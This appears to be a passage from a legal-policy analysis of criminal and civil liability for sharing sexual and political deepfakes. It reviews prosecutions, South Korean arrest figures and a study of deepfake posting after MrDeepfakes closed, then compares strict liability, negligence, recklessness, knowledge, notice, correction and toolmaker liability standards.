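Publicised prosecutions over sexual deepfakes have mostly been of people accused of making the images as well as posting them. Authorities have also pursued website operators, and a few defendants only possessed the material. Cases against people like Chloe or Dev, who passed on a fake that somebody else had made, are hard to find.

The table sorts cases by the defendant's role and by the evidence that they knew what the material was. The charges and arrests are allegations.

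| Case | Role | Evidence of knowledge | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Strahler, Ohio | Maker who shared | AI tools on his phone; threats to victims | 15 years in prison, mainly for other crimes |
| Cornelius Shannon, New Jersey | Publisher; officials also allege making | At least 360 albums of deepfakes | Charged |
| Arturo Hernandez, Texas | Publisher; officials also allege making | Albums in which ordinary photographs turn into deepfakes | Charged |
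| Anthony Rotondo, Australia | Publisher | He defied a removal notice | Civil penalty of A$343,500 |
| Police officer, Seoul | Alleged maker, distributor and possessor | He allegedly made fakes of people he knew | In detention |
| Man in Washington County, Utah | Possessor | Altered images on his phone | 5 years in prison |
| Alleged administrator of CFAKE, France | Site operator | The site was devoted to fakes | Arrested |
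| Operators of 12 sites, Manhattan | Site operators | The sites advertised deepfakes by name | Domains seized, nobody charged |
| Briver LLC, San Francisco | Operator of generating sites | Producing the images was the service | Injunction and $100,000 penalty |

### People who made and posted deepfakes

James Strahler was probably the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with nude images, some real and some synthetic. He made a video that showed one woman in sex acts with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also threatened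 rape, demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers, and put the faces of local boys into sexual videos.

*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years on 8 September. Very little of that can be for publishing deepfakes of adults, which carries at most two years under the Act. That offence also did not exist until 19 May 2025, so it can cover only the last few weeks of his campaign. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for someone who only published a deepfake.

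The case also does not clarify what "knowingly publish" means. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and made the videos himself, so he could not have claimed he thought they were real. His threats were ample evidence that he meant to cause harm.

The charges against Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez come closer to testing liability for publication alone. Prosecutors allege that Shannon published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and Hernandez about 113 albums depicting about 50, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (May 2026). Some of the women in Hernandez's albums are not public figures.

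Prosecutors charged both men with publishing the images, and the Act does not require proof of who made them. But the US attorney said the defendants had used technology "to create images", and an FBI official described a scheme to create and distribute them. If they are right, both men made images as well as sharing them. Even if Hernandez copied every album from someone else, he would struggle to claim he thought the images were real, because the albums start with ordinary pictures of the women, which then morph into sexual ones.

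William Yeates received the first sentence under Australia's federal deepfake offence and avoided immediate prison. The court found that he had no malicious motive. The offence does not require an intention to harm, so such a finding can reduce a sentence but cannot lead to an acquittal.

Australia has also used civil penalties. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes, then one of the best-known sites for such material. The country's online safety regulator brought the case and, as in other civil penalty proceedings of this kind, did not have to prove what the defendant knew. A defendant can rely on a reasonable mistake of fact, but Rotondo could not, because he had refused to remove the images when the regulator told him to.

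### Looking for people who only shared

Prosecutors may be pursuing people who only share, despite the lack of clear cases. A charge of publishing or distributing often looks the same whether or not the defendant made the file, and group cases can also hide the difference. Seoul Shinmun's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) describes eight boys whom police accused of making and sharing deepfakes of ten girls at their middle school. One boy may have made most of the pictures while others only forwarded them, but the report attributes both acts to the group. Police sent four of the boys to prosecutors and the other four, who were under 14, to a juvenile court.

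Investigators also have practical reasons to start with makers. A victim who finds a fake wants to know where it came from, and knowledge is easier to prove against a maker. Pursuing someone who uploads hundreds of albums is also a better use of time than pursuing someone who reposted one video. In the Singapore crocodile case, the only reported charges were against the man who made the picture.

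Courts do convict people who merely pass on real recordings, as the Gwangju appeal court did when it fined the Torrent user. His case suggests that a sharer of synthetic media could also be convicted where one offence covers both real and synthetic images, or where separate offences have the same elements. No court in these cases has had to decide how to treat a sharer who only suspected that a video was fake, and prosecutors could avoid the question by continuing to choose defendants like Strahler.

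### Operators of sites

Site operators can rarely claim not to know what their sites are for. On 14 September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it had taken over the domains of 12 sites selling sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. The sites carried almost nothing else and explicitly advertised the material as deepfake pornography. Their names included "AI Celebs" and "All Deepfake" (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026).

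Nobody has been charged. The seizures are based on a state offence that carries a maximum of one year in jail, and they began with a complaint from one woman who had found images of herself. District Attorney Alvin Bragg told reporters that many similar sites were still running and that the people hosting the content were a good place to start. That approach would make people who share the content a low priority.

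Three months earlier, federal authorities had made the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* explains that Italian police alerted U.S. authorities to CFAKE.com, and that American investigators then shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. On 10 June, French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges.

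A judge needs only probable cause to believe that someone used the domain for a crime to issue a seizure warrant, so the warrant does not establish what any particular uploader knew. TechSpot reports that the man in Nice is suspected of being an administrator and that investigators counted 200,000 user accounts on the site. Many of those users may never have uploaded anything, but one arrest still leaves the conduct of many people unexamined.

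San Francisco's city attorney sued companies whose websites generate nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Briver LLC agreed to a permanent injunction and $100,000 in penalties, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). A civil settlement is quicker than a criminal trial, and the city doesn't have to prove anyone's mental state beyond reasonable doubt.

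### People who possessed the material

The American possession cases concern child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026) describes a Utah man who received 60 months after officers found digitally altered material of this kind on his phone. Cole notes that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if no real child is depicted. The defendant in that case still faces charges of producing and distributing such material.

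South Korea also punishes possession of sexual deepfakes of adults, and often combines possession charges with others. In *'AI 성착취물 유포' 현직 경찰관 구속* (2026), Chae reports that investigators detained a Seoul police officer in September, accusing him of making and distributing fake nudes of acquaintances and possessing about 5,600 illegal videos. With a court's permission to use false identities, Busan police had infiltrated Telegram rooms where people shared such fakes. Undercover officers in these rooms can record what members say about the files, which is good evidence of what the members knew.

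### South Korea's arrest figures

South Korea publishes the most detailed counts, though news reports often mix up what they cover. During a crackdown from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, police recorded 1,827 deepfake-related sexual offences, solved 1,462 of them and arrested 1,438 people. "Arrest" here means that police identified and booked a suspect. They detained 72 of those suspects, so about 95% stayed out of custody. The figures do not include convictions.

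The Korea Herald reports that 895 deepfake suspects, or 61.8%, were teenagers. However, 895 is 62.2% of 1,438, a difference too small to matter.

Other totals for the same crackdown count different sets of cases. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) gives 1,553 reported cases of "false video" crimes. The total of 1,827 also includes child sexual exploitation material made with deepfake technology, which implies 274 such cases.

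| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,553 | Reported false-video offences | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 |
| 1,827 | Those offences plus deepfaked child exploitation material | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 |
| 1,438 | People arrested for the 1,827 offences | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 |
| 3,557 | People arrested for all digital sexual violence | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 |
| 1,506 | People arrested for all digital sexual violence | Six months from 17 Nov 2025 |
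| 3,430 | People arrested for all digital sexual violence | 17 Nov 2025 to 31 Oct 2026 |

The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, an account of a forum in Seoul, repeats the older figures but introduces two errors. It describes the 1,553 cases as 35.2% of all cybersex crimes "detected", but they are 35.2% of the 4,413 crimes reported. It also gives 1,761 of the 3,557 suspects, or 47.6%, as teenagers. The percentage matches the police figures, but 47.6% of 3,557 is about 1,693.

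Edaily's *`아동성착취물 2000개` 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026) and Kim's *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (2026) both give the newest total, 3,430 arrests. This includes arrests unrelated to deepfakes, so it should be compared with the earlier crackdown's total of 3,557, not its 1,438 deepfake arrests. The total fell by 4%, but the newer crackdown was 16 days shorter, and police arrested between 9.7 and 9.8 people a day in both.

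Neither year's total separates sharers from makers. Jang (2026), in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, lists the 1,506 people in the six-month figure as those who produced material or ran distribution networks, those who distributed it, and those who bought, possessed or viewed it. Police detained 87 of them, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026).

In England and Wales, the sharing offence covers both real and synthetic images, so a count of prosecutions under it cannot show how many involved deepfakes. The newer making offence applies to synthetic images, so its figures are easier to interpret, but they will cover only the people who make the images.

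### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. A week later the website MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined whether people then posted fewer sexual deepfakes on three other sites. These were the anonymous forum 4chan and two pornography sites, which the study calls Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

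The difficulty is knowing how many posts there would have been without the two events. The researchers estimated this with a method called synthetic control, in which "synthetic" has nothing to do with synthetic media. It works as follows:

1. Count the weekly posts in a section devoted to deepfakes and in the same site's other pornographic sections.
2. Using only the weeks before 28 April, find the weighted average of the other sections that best matches the deepfake section. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.
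3. Keep those weights and calculate the same average for the following 23 weeks. This is the estimate of what would have happened anyway.
4. Subtract the estimate from the actual number of posts each week. The difference is the gap.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the other sections, as though the events had targeted it. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the match became after 28 April. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or about 0.037, the lowest possible with this many sections.

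| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
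| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap on Website A is about half of that section's average weekly posts over the whole period. On Website B it is just over a tenth, and there was no significant change in the sections for "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The 4chan result has a p-value of 0.100, which is the lowest possible with ten sections but above the usual threshold of 0.05. Posts on that board mainly reflect demand. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

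Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity between sites without reducing it. The finding that posts did not fall on these sites is solid, but it is less certain that users moved there from MrDeepfakes, partly because of timing. Posts on Website A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to Britain's 16 March deadline for sites to assess their risks under the Online Safety Act. The gap remained, at 762.7 posts a week, when the researchers moved the starting date back to that deadline. On 4chan, an outage from 14 to 25 April ended just before the vote, so it is hard to separate the effect of the Act from the board's recovery.

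The size of the increase is also hard to explain by users moving from MrDeepfakes. The study cites figures for that site that total 48,734 posts over its seven years, or about 130 a week. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times that weekly rate. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, and posts may contain more on one site than on another, but something else probably drove the growth as well.

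Better and cheaper image generators would increase posts in a section for AI images without affecting a section for amateur photographs, and the method would attribute that increase to the Act. On Website B, the "AI-generated" tag may also include pictures of people who do not exist. The study warns that the site's users may have changed how they tag posts.

The study cannot separate the effects of the House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes, because they happened a week apart. Its data end on 30 September 2025, more than six months before Strahler's plea and almost eight months before platforms had to remove images on request. It therefore measured how users responded to the prospect of enforcement, when almost none had taken place. Website A's operators might not comply with the removal duty anyway, since the site has no procedure for removal requests and appears to be run through infrastructure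 associated with Belize.

### What arrest counts can show about deterrence

A rise in arrests can mean that more people are committing the crime, more victims are reporting it, police are better at solving it, or the law covers more conduct. All four may have happened at once in South Korea. Solved cases of digital sexual violence rose by 50% in the 2024–25 crackdown, from 2,273 to 3,411. Most of the increase came from a 35% rise in reports, and the rest came from police solving a larger share of reported cases, up from 69.5% to 77.3%.

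Reports may have risen for reasons unrelated to how many people were making deepfakes. The crackdown began two weeks after the law started to punish people who merely possessed or watched deepfakes, and a few months after the scandal over fakes of classmates had made victims more aware of the problem. Officials told The Korea Herald that easier AI tools and the broader law both contributed to the increase in arrests. The flat daily rate in 2025–26 could mean that the new penalties had begun to deter people, or that police had as many cases as they could handle.

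The counts do show that police can find suspects, even on foreign services that often don't cooperate. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received responses to about 58%, according to The Korea Times. But the suspects they find may not be typical. When a boy makes fakes of his classmates, the victims can guess who he is, whereas an adult who posts fakes of strangers through a service that ignores the police may never appear in the figures. This could partly explain the high share of teenagers among suspects.

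Penalties can deter only people who know about them and think they might be caught. A police officer at the Seoul forum said that many young suspects had not realised they were committing a serious offence. Suspects have an obvious reason to say so, but raising the maximum sentence from five years to seven will have made no difference to any who were telling the truth.

A better test would repeat the Princeton comparison with data from after May 2026, when platforms had removal duties and people had begun to go to prison. Regular surveys asking people whether they had been victims would also help, because the answers do not depend on how hard the police are working. For sharers, a simpler first step would be for Korean police to publish separate figures for making, distributing, possessing and viewing, since a student who forwards one file currently adds as much to the total as the operator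 of a network that sells thousands.

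## Strict liability, negligence, recklessness or knowledge: the case for each

Courts have rarely had to decide how much someone who only shares synthetic media must know to be liable, so few precedents limit legislators' choice of standard. A standard that is too lenient leaves victims of fakes unprotected, while one that is too strict makes people stop sharing genuine recordings, which also harms those who would have seen or heard them. A simple model of one sharer's decision helps to compare the options.

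### When a check is worth making

Suppose Dev is about to repost a video. Let p be the chance that it is fake, H the harm from sharing a fake, d the chance that a check catches a fake, and c the burden of checking, with H and c in the same unit. A check prevents harm only if the video is fake and the check catches it, so the average harm prevented is p × d × H. Under a negligence standard, Dev must check when c is less than that amount. American lawyers call this kind of comparison the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who used it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept someone on board.

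Suppose p is 0.07, roughly the chance that an unlabelled post was synthetic in the earlier example, H is 1,000 and c is 5. A search for the original footage might catch 80% of fakes, which makes it worth 0.07 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 56, so Dev is negligent if he skips it. A second look at a well-made picture might catch only 5%, which makes it worth 3.5. That is less than it costs, so he is not negligent if he skips it.

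A court that follows this reasoning has to identify the check Dev skipped and estimate how well it would have worked on this video, rather than find only that he should have been more careful.

### How strict liability silences people

Now suppose Dev is liable for every fake he shares, however convincing. If a post has a 7% chance of being fake, the authorities act against 1% of shared fakes, and the penalty is 10,000, his expected liability for sharing the post is 0.07 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 7. If he gains only 5 from sharing it, he won't share it, even though it is 93% likely to be real.

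Checking first does not change his decision. The search costs 5 and misses 20% of fakes, so he still faces an expected liability of 1.4, for a total cost of 6.4.

| | A check catches 80% of fakes | A check catches 5% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the check | 56 | 3.5 |
| Dev's lowest cost under negligence | 5, if he checks | 0, without checking |
| Dev's lowest cost under strict liability | 6.4, if he checks | 7, without checking |

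Strict liability and negligence differ most when no useful check exists. Strict liability cannot make Dev more careful in that case, so it only makes him share less. When a good check exists, negligence also discourages him from sharing, because the burden of the check is as great as what he gains from it.

His silence is sometimes better than an unchecked post. The expected harm from an unchecked post is 0.07 × 1,000 = 70, far more than the 5 he gains. His silence leaves other people worse off only if each real video is worth more than about 70 to them, which is plausible for footage of a police shooting but not for a stranger's sexual video.

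These numbers are illustrative, and the model omits a good deal:

- Dev does not know p, and a check can also make him reject a real video.
- Courts make mistakes, and even an innocent person may have to pay a lawyer.
- Most people fear a small chance of ruin more than its average cost.
- One repost among thousands may add almost no harm, or may be the one that the victim's employer sees.
- The model gives no weight to the injustice of punishing somebody who did nothing wrong.

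The last omission matters little for a removal order but a great deal for a prison sentence.

### Strict liability and the 2025 proposal

The woman in the sexual video suffers the same harm whatever Dev believed, and she has no way to prove what he was thinking. Anyone who is unsure about a video can choose not to share it. *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), a report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, records a similar argument about false messages. The Community Security Trust, a British charity that monitors antisemitism, argued that the effect on the victim should matter more than the sender's belief.

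The main objection is that strict liability treats Dev like Ben. It would also pressure people who share genuine news, for the reasons above, and would face constitutional difficulties in the United States.

*The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a preprint on English law, proposes strict liability for sexual deepfakes on the basis that the person shown did not consent. The proposed offence covers only people who make the images. The preprint recommends no new offence for people who share them. It criticises sharing offences that depend on motive, although England's basic sharing offence does not require a particular motive.

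The preprint may also use "strict liability" too loosely. It argues that lack of consent is the accepted standard for most sexual offences, but in England those offences generally excuse a reasonable mistake about consent. If the proposal would also excuse such a mistake, it is close to a negligence standard, which Parliament has since adopted for making intimate images. Otherwise, the only additional people it would punish are those who reasonably believed the woman consented.

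Few makers will have such grounds and still be wrong, because a maker like Ana can ask the woman before she starts. A sharer usually cannot ask, and an impostor's account on a subscription site could fool almost anyone. The case for strict liability is therefore weaker for sharers than for the makers the proposal covers.

### Negligence

Of the four standards, only negligence makes Dev liable for skipping an easy, effective check but not when no check would have helped. It also lets a victim recover damages from someone who ignored an obvious warning, without having to prove that the person noticed it.

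Judges and jurors assess Dev's check afterwards, when they know the video was fake and which search would have exposed it. Dev has to guess in advance what they will consider reasonable. If he can't, he may react much as he would to strict liability and share nothing controversial.

A criminal conviction for negligence also punishes someone for a risk he may never have considered. In its work on false messages, the Law Commission considered punishing senders who "ought to have known" that a message was false. It rejected the idea because it did not want an offence requiring so little culpability, and because it doubted that the interference with free expression would be proportionate. That reasoning is much less persuasive against civil damages, which compensate the victim without convicting Dev of a crime.

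### Recklessness

Chloe recognised a risk and imposed it on somebody else. A court can punish her without deciding what a reasonable person would have noticed, and without threatening people who sincerely believe what they share. Under a knowledge standard, she would escape punishment. Alisdair Gillespie, a law professor, warned the Law Commission of this gap, noting that people could spread harmful content by retweeting it without knowing it is false.

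Several free speech groups opposed a recklessness standard in the same consultation. English PEN, a writers' organisation, would have accepted it for messages aimed at one person. But it argued that a public post is always likely to upset somebody, so awareness of a risk would be trivial to prove and the offence would in effect become one of strict liability. ARTICLE 19, another free speech group, gave the example of a user who shares real footage of a terrorist attack knowing it will distress the victims' families.

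These groups' objection was to recklessness about harm. A person who posts genuine footage may foresee distress without doubting that the footage is genuine, so the objection is weaker against an offence of recklessness about whether footage is fake. A statute could address the remaining concern by requiring that the person was aware of a specific warning about the video, such as the comments Chloe read.

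The Law Commission dropped recklessness from its proposed offence of sending harmful messages, partly because it expected platforms to have legal duties covering some harmful but lawful content. It called this condition "crucial". Parliament later removed those planned duties for content that adults see, so one of the Commission's reasons for leaving platforms, rather than the criminal law, to deal with reckless senders is now much weaker.

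### Knowledge

Under a knowledge standard, a person who believes what he posts is not liable. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the Law Commission that many people share false information unknowingly or without enough scrutiny, and that media literacy programmes are a better response than the law. The Commission recommended an offence that requires a person to know the information is false and intend to cause harm. Philp (2022), then a junior minister, accepted the recommendation for the government in *Government interim response to the Law Commission's Modernising Communications Offences report*, and the offence became section 179 of the Online Safety Act.

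The standard gives Dev no legal reason to check. In the model, he loses nothing by staying ignorant, while a check costs 5 and may give him the knowledge that makes sharing a crime. Treating wilful blindness as knowledge changes this only if he is already fairly sure that the video is fake. Samuel Rowe, who also responded to the consultation, wanted the offence to cover wilful blindness because actual knowledge is hard to prove. The Commission replied that jurors can already infer knowledge when somebody deliberately avoids learning the truth.

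For a criminal offence of spreading political fakes, the serious options are to require knowledge or recklessness. A knowledge standard protects speech better, but it misses people who suspect a video is fake and share it anyway, whom a recklessness standard would cover. Recklessness about the fakery is easier to accept if prosecutors must also prove that the sharer intended serious harm, because someone who doubts a video and posts it to hurt a person deserves little sympathy.

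### Sexual and political content

The Law Commission chose different standards for different content. A year after its report on false messages, it recommended five offences on intimate images, described on its project page *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*. As the Law Gazette reported, a mistake about consent would be an excuse under the basic offence only if it was reasonable, whereas any honest mistake excuses a person who shares a false message.

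The difference is sensible. For the sexual video, p should be the chance that the woman did not consent. If p is, say, 0.5 for a clip from an unknown source, the expected harm is 500, and the public loses almost nothing if Dev keeps the clip to himself. He can ask himself what reason he has to think she agreed, without having to detect a fake, so a rule based on reasonable belief places little burden on him.

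Genuine political recordings are valuable to people other than the sharer, and most people cannot tell by looking whether a recording is genuine. A genuine emergency warning is worth even more. If it is worth 5,000 to the neighbours, sharing an unchecked warning has an expected benefit of 0.93 × 5,000 = 4,650 and an expected harm of 70. A check could still be worthwhile if it takes a minute, but not if it takes an hour while a chemical leak spreads.

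Some content falls into both groups, such as a sexual deepfake of an election candidate. Voters can discuss the deepfake without seeing it, so the stricter rule for sexual images should apply, with an exception for reporting that hides the intimate parts.

### Prison, damages and removal

The case for requiring fault depends on what the defendant stands to lose. Prison takes away people's freedom and marks them as wrongdoers, so it should require that they at least recognised the risk they were taking. The English offences on intimate images depart from this, because negligence about consent can lead to prison. That is easier to defend when the sentence is six months than when it is several years. A fine would usually be enough for someone who was only careless.

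Somebody has to bear the loss, and damages determine who. If Dev skipped a check that would probably have exposed the fake, it is fairer for him to pay for the harm his post caused than for the victim to. If no check would have helped, he and the victim are both innocent, and the argument for making him pay is much weaker.

A removal order only requires Dev to take down one post. McGlynn and Rackley (2021), two legal scholars who study image-based sexual abuse, urged the Law Commission to support new powers for civil and criminal courts to order the deletion and removal of intimate images. A court need not find fault to make such an order, because the purpose is to correct a continuing harm, not to assign blame for the past. If Dev then defies the order, he does so knowingly, so penalising him is consistent with even the strictest knowledge standard.

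### Private people, news outlets and large accounts

The same formula can require more of some sharers than others. In the examples below, p is still 0.07. The harm grows with the audience, and a newsroom's check costs more but is more thorough.

| Sharer | H | d | c | Value of the check | Must the sharer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private person with 30 followers | 10 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.56 | No |
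| Account with a million followers | 100,000 | 0.8 | 5 | 5,600 | Yes |
| National news outlet | 100,000 | 0.9 | 500 | 6,300 | Yes |

Even the second look that was worth only 3.5 to Dev would be worth 350 to the large account. Its owner may have no journalistic training, but can wait ten minutes or ask somebody who has it. Journalists at a news outlet have colleagues to consult, and their audience assumes that they have checked.

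However, follower counts are a rough guide, because a person with 30 followers can start a chain of shares that reaches millions. A fixed statutory threshold would also encourage people to split their audience between accounts. Courts could instead treat reach and experience as factors when they decide what care was reasonable.

Section 179 takes the opposite approach, exempting recognised news publishers. The two approaches are compatible if the exemption covers only criminal liability. Governments have more reason to prosecute a newspaper that embarrasses them than to prosecute a private user, so an exemption from prosecution protects the press. A civil duty of care would still give editors a reason to verify a video. Large accounts that are not news publishers would get no exemption, which is a problem for independent journalists who do the same work.

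### Liability after notice

Under a notice rule, Dev would not be liable for his first repost but would become liable if he left the video up after a credible complaint. This largely solves the detection problem, since he does not have to spot the fake himself. It also gives the victim an easy way to make an innocent sharer aware that the video is fake.

A notice is much better evidence about consent than about whether a video is fake, because a candidate may deny a genuine recording. Suppose the people shown complain about 95% of fakes and falsely complain about 20% of genuine videos. A complaint then raises the chance that a video is fake from 7% to about 26%. That is a good reason to check the video, but it is still probably genuine, so the complaint alone is a poor reason to delete it.

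A notice about political content should therefore include evidence, such as the original footage or proof that the candidate was elsewhere. The rule also needs to give Dev a short time to respond and to penalize people who knowingly send false notices. Without that penalty, a politician with a legal team could frighten hundreds of private users into deleting a genuine recording.

Delay is the more serious weakness. If the election video appears two days before the vote, most of the damage may be done before Dev opens the complaint. He may never open it if he rarely uses the account. Platforms could notify everyone who has reposted a file, but that would still come too late for viewers who had already watched it. Notice therefore works best as an addition to liability for people who knew or suspected from the start.

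### Duties to delete or correct

A correction leaves the video up and adds a statement that it is false. If the authority is wrong about the video, viewers can still judge for themselves, so less is lost than with a deletion. Corrections suit the election video and the false emergency but not the sexual video, where a notice saying that it is fake does not reduce the exposure of the person shown.

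Singapore already allows correction orders without proof of fault. Under section 11(4) of POFMA, which LawPlayer reproduces, a person can receive a Correction Direction even if he did not know, and had no reason to believe, that his statement was false. He may have to place a correction notice beside every copy he has communicated in Singapore, or publish the notice in a newspaper. Dev could therefore receive a direction even if his post was not a crime under section 7.

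Ignoring a POFMA direction without a reasonable excuse can lead to a fine of up to S$20,000, a year in jail, or both, according to If Only Singaporeans' *POFMA no. 79* (2024), a blog post that reproduces press reports. It reports that the authorities referred Kokila Annamalai, a campaigner against the death penalty, for investigation after she refused to put a correction on her posts about death row prisoners. The home affairs ministry said she could have challenged the direction in court.

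Her case shows the danger of letting a government decide which statements about itself are false, although it did not involve synthetic media. Under POFMA, ministers start the process and the recipient has to go to court to stop it. A safer law would require the authority to persuade an independent judge first, with an urgent procedure before elections. It would also limit the duty to fabricated recordings, because whether a recording is genuine is usually a narrower question than whether a criticism of the government is fair.

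Even a court-ordered correction compels someone to publish words he may not believe. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Correction orders*, part of its work on serious invasions of privacy, records an objection by Guardian News that such orders would needlessly restrict free speech. Dev would be less uncomfortable if the platform attached the notice in its own name. The commission also notes that a defendant who has already made a correction owes less in damages, which rewards him for acting before he is ordered to.

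Research on warnings suggests that corrections have a limited effect on what viewers believe, and some people who saw the original never see the correction. But a duty to correct is easy to meet and can spare Dev from worse, so it is reasonable to ask this first of an honest sharer. Someone who knowingly posted the fake should not escape punishment by adding a correction a week later.

### Moving responsibility to the toolmaker

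Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, argue that American courts should look past users and platforms to the companies that build generative AI. Users are too numerous, often anonymous and usually unable to pay, and Section 230 protects platforms. These companies profit from the technology and can change it. They are the "cheapest cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

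The proposal relies on product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product. A design is defective if it lacks a safety measure that was worth its cost. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would treat a tool as defective if it lets people create sexual deepfakes of identifiable people instantly, anonymously and untraceably. A company could avoid liability by recording who made each image and preventing users from uploading photographs to turn into sexual images. It would not be liable for harm that occurred despite reasonable precautions.

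A comparison of costs and benefits favours holding toolmakers to a standard close to negligence. A toolmaker knows that its own output is synthetic, and it can spread the cost of one safeguard over millions of images. For example, a filter that costs $1 million a year would prevent $5 million of harm if it stopped 5,000 sexual deepfakes that would each have done $1,000 of harm.

Product liability claims against toolmakers face considerable legal obstacles. American law traditionally defines a product as something tangible, although a federal court in Florida has treated the chatbot app Character.AI as one. Courts seldom award product liability damages for emotional harm without physical injury. A toolmaker will also argue that the user caused the harm. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable if a child fires it. The comparison fits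 an app marketed for undressing people much better than it fits a general image generator, which most customers use harmlessly.

The suggested safeguards have gaps as well. A ban on uploads protects private people whose images were not in the model's training data, but a user may still be able to generate a celebrity's likeness by typing her name. If a company releases its code, others can remove the safeguards. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a licence forbidding this could satisfy the company's duty of care, but the victim would then be left with an anonymous programmer to sue. They accept that determined users will get round the safeguards, but expect the extra effort to deter casual ones.

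They also doubt that the approach works for political deepfakes. No single person suffers the harm to democracy, so courts may find that the toolmaker owed nobody a duty of care. They hope that safeguards against sexual deepfakes will make political ones easier to trace. But the safeguards they describe for sexual output would do little about a non-sexual deepfake, such as a candidate's fake confession, unless the toolmaker made every image of a real person traceable.

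Toolmaker liability therefore works well alongside liability for sharers but is a poor replacement for it. Ana's tool labelled her video, but Ben cropped the label out. No improvement to the tool's design would have made Chloe take the comments seriously. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues observe that people who spread an image can be easier to identify than its creator, because they share it on social media or in group chats. That weakens their dismissal of claims against users, especially if the victim mainly wants the copies deleted.

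### Criminal liability of AI providers

While product liability concerns money, *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the people responsible for an AI model could be guilty of a crime in Germany when a user generates child sexual abuse material. Two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars worked through hypothetical cases separately, then resolved their differences.

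They concluded that the user is normally the main offender and that the person responsible for the model can be guilty of aiding him. That could be a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative, because German criminal law applies only to individuals. Negligence is not enough. The person must have acted with intention, for which dolus eventualis suffices, so the issue is whether he accepted the risk that users would generate such material. Several facts bear on that:

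- **Moderation.** If state-of-the-art safeguards reduce the risk to a tolerable level, liability for aiding is unlikely. Missing or outdated safeguards suggest that he accepted the risk.
- **Terms of use.** A clause forbidding the material gives no protection and can even show that he foresaw the abuse.
- **Stated purpose.** Advertising nudity as a possible output can help to prove intention.
- **Form of release.** For a model that people download and run themselves, the safeguards must be adequate at the time of the download. For a hosted service, they must be adequate at every request.

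The EU's safe harbour for hosts depends on not knowing about illegal content, so a company that stores users' images might conclude it is safer not to look. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless recommend hosted models, because the provider can monitor them and correct problems. They add that people with technical experience may struggle to claim they trusted that nobody would misuse the model.

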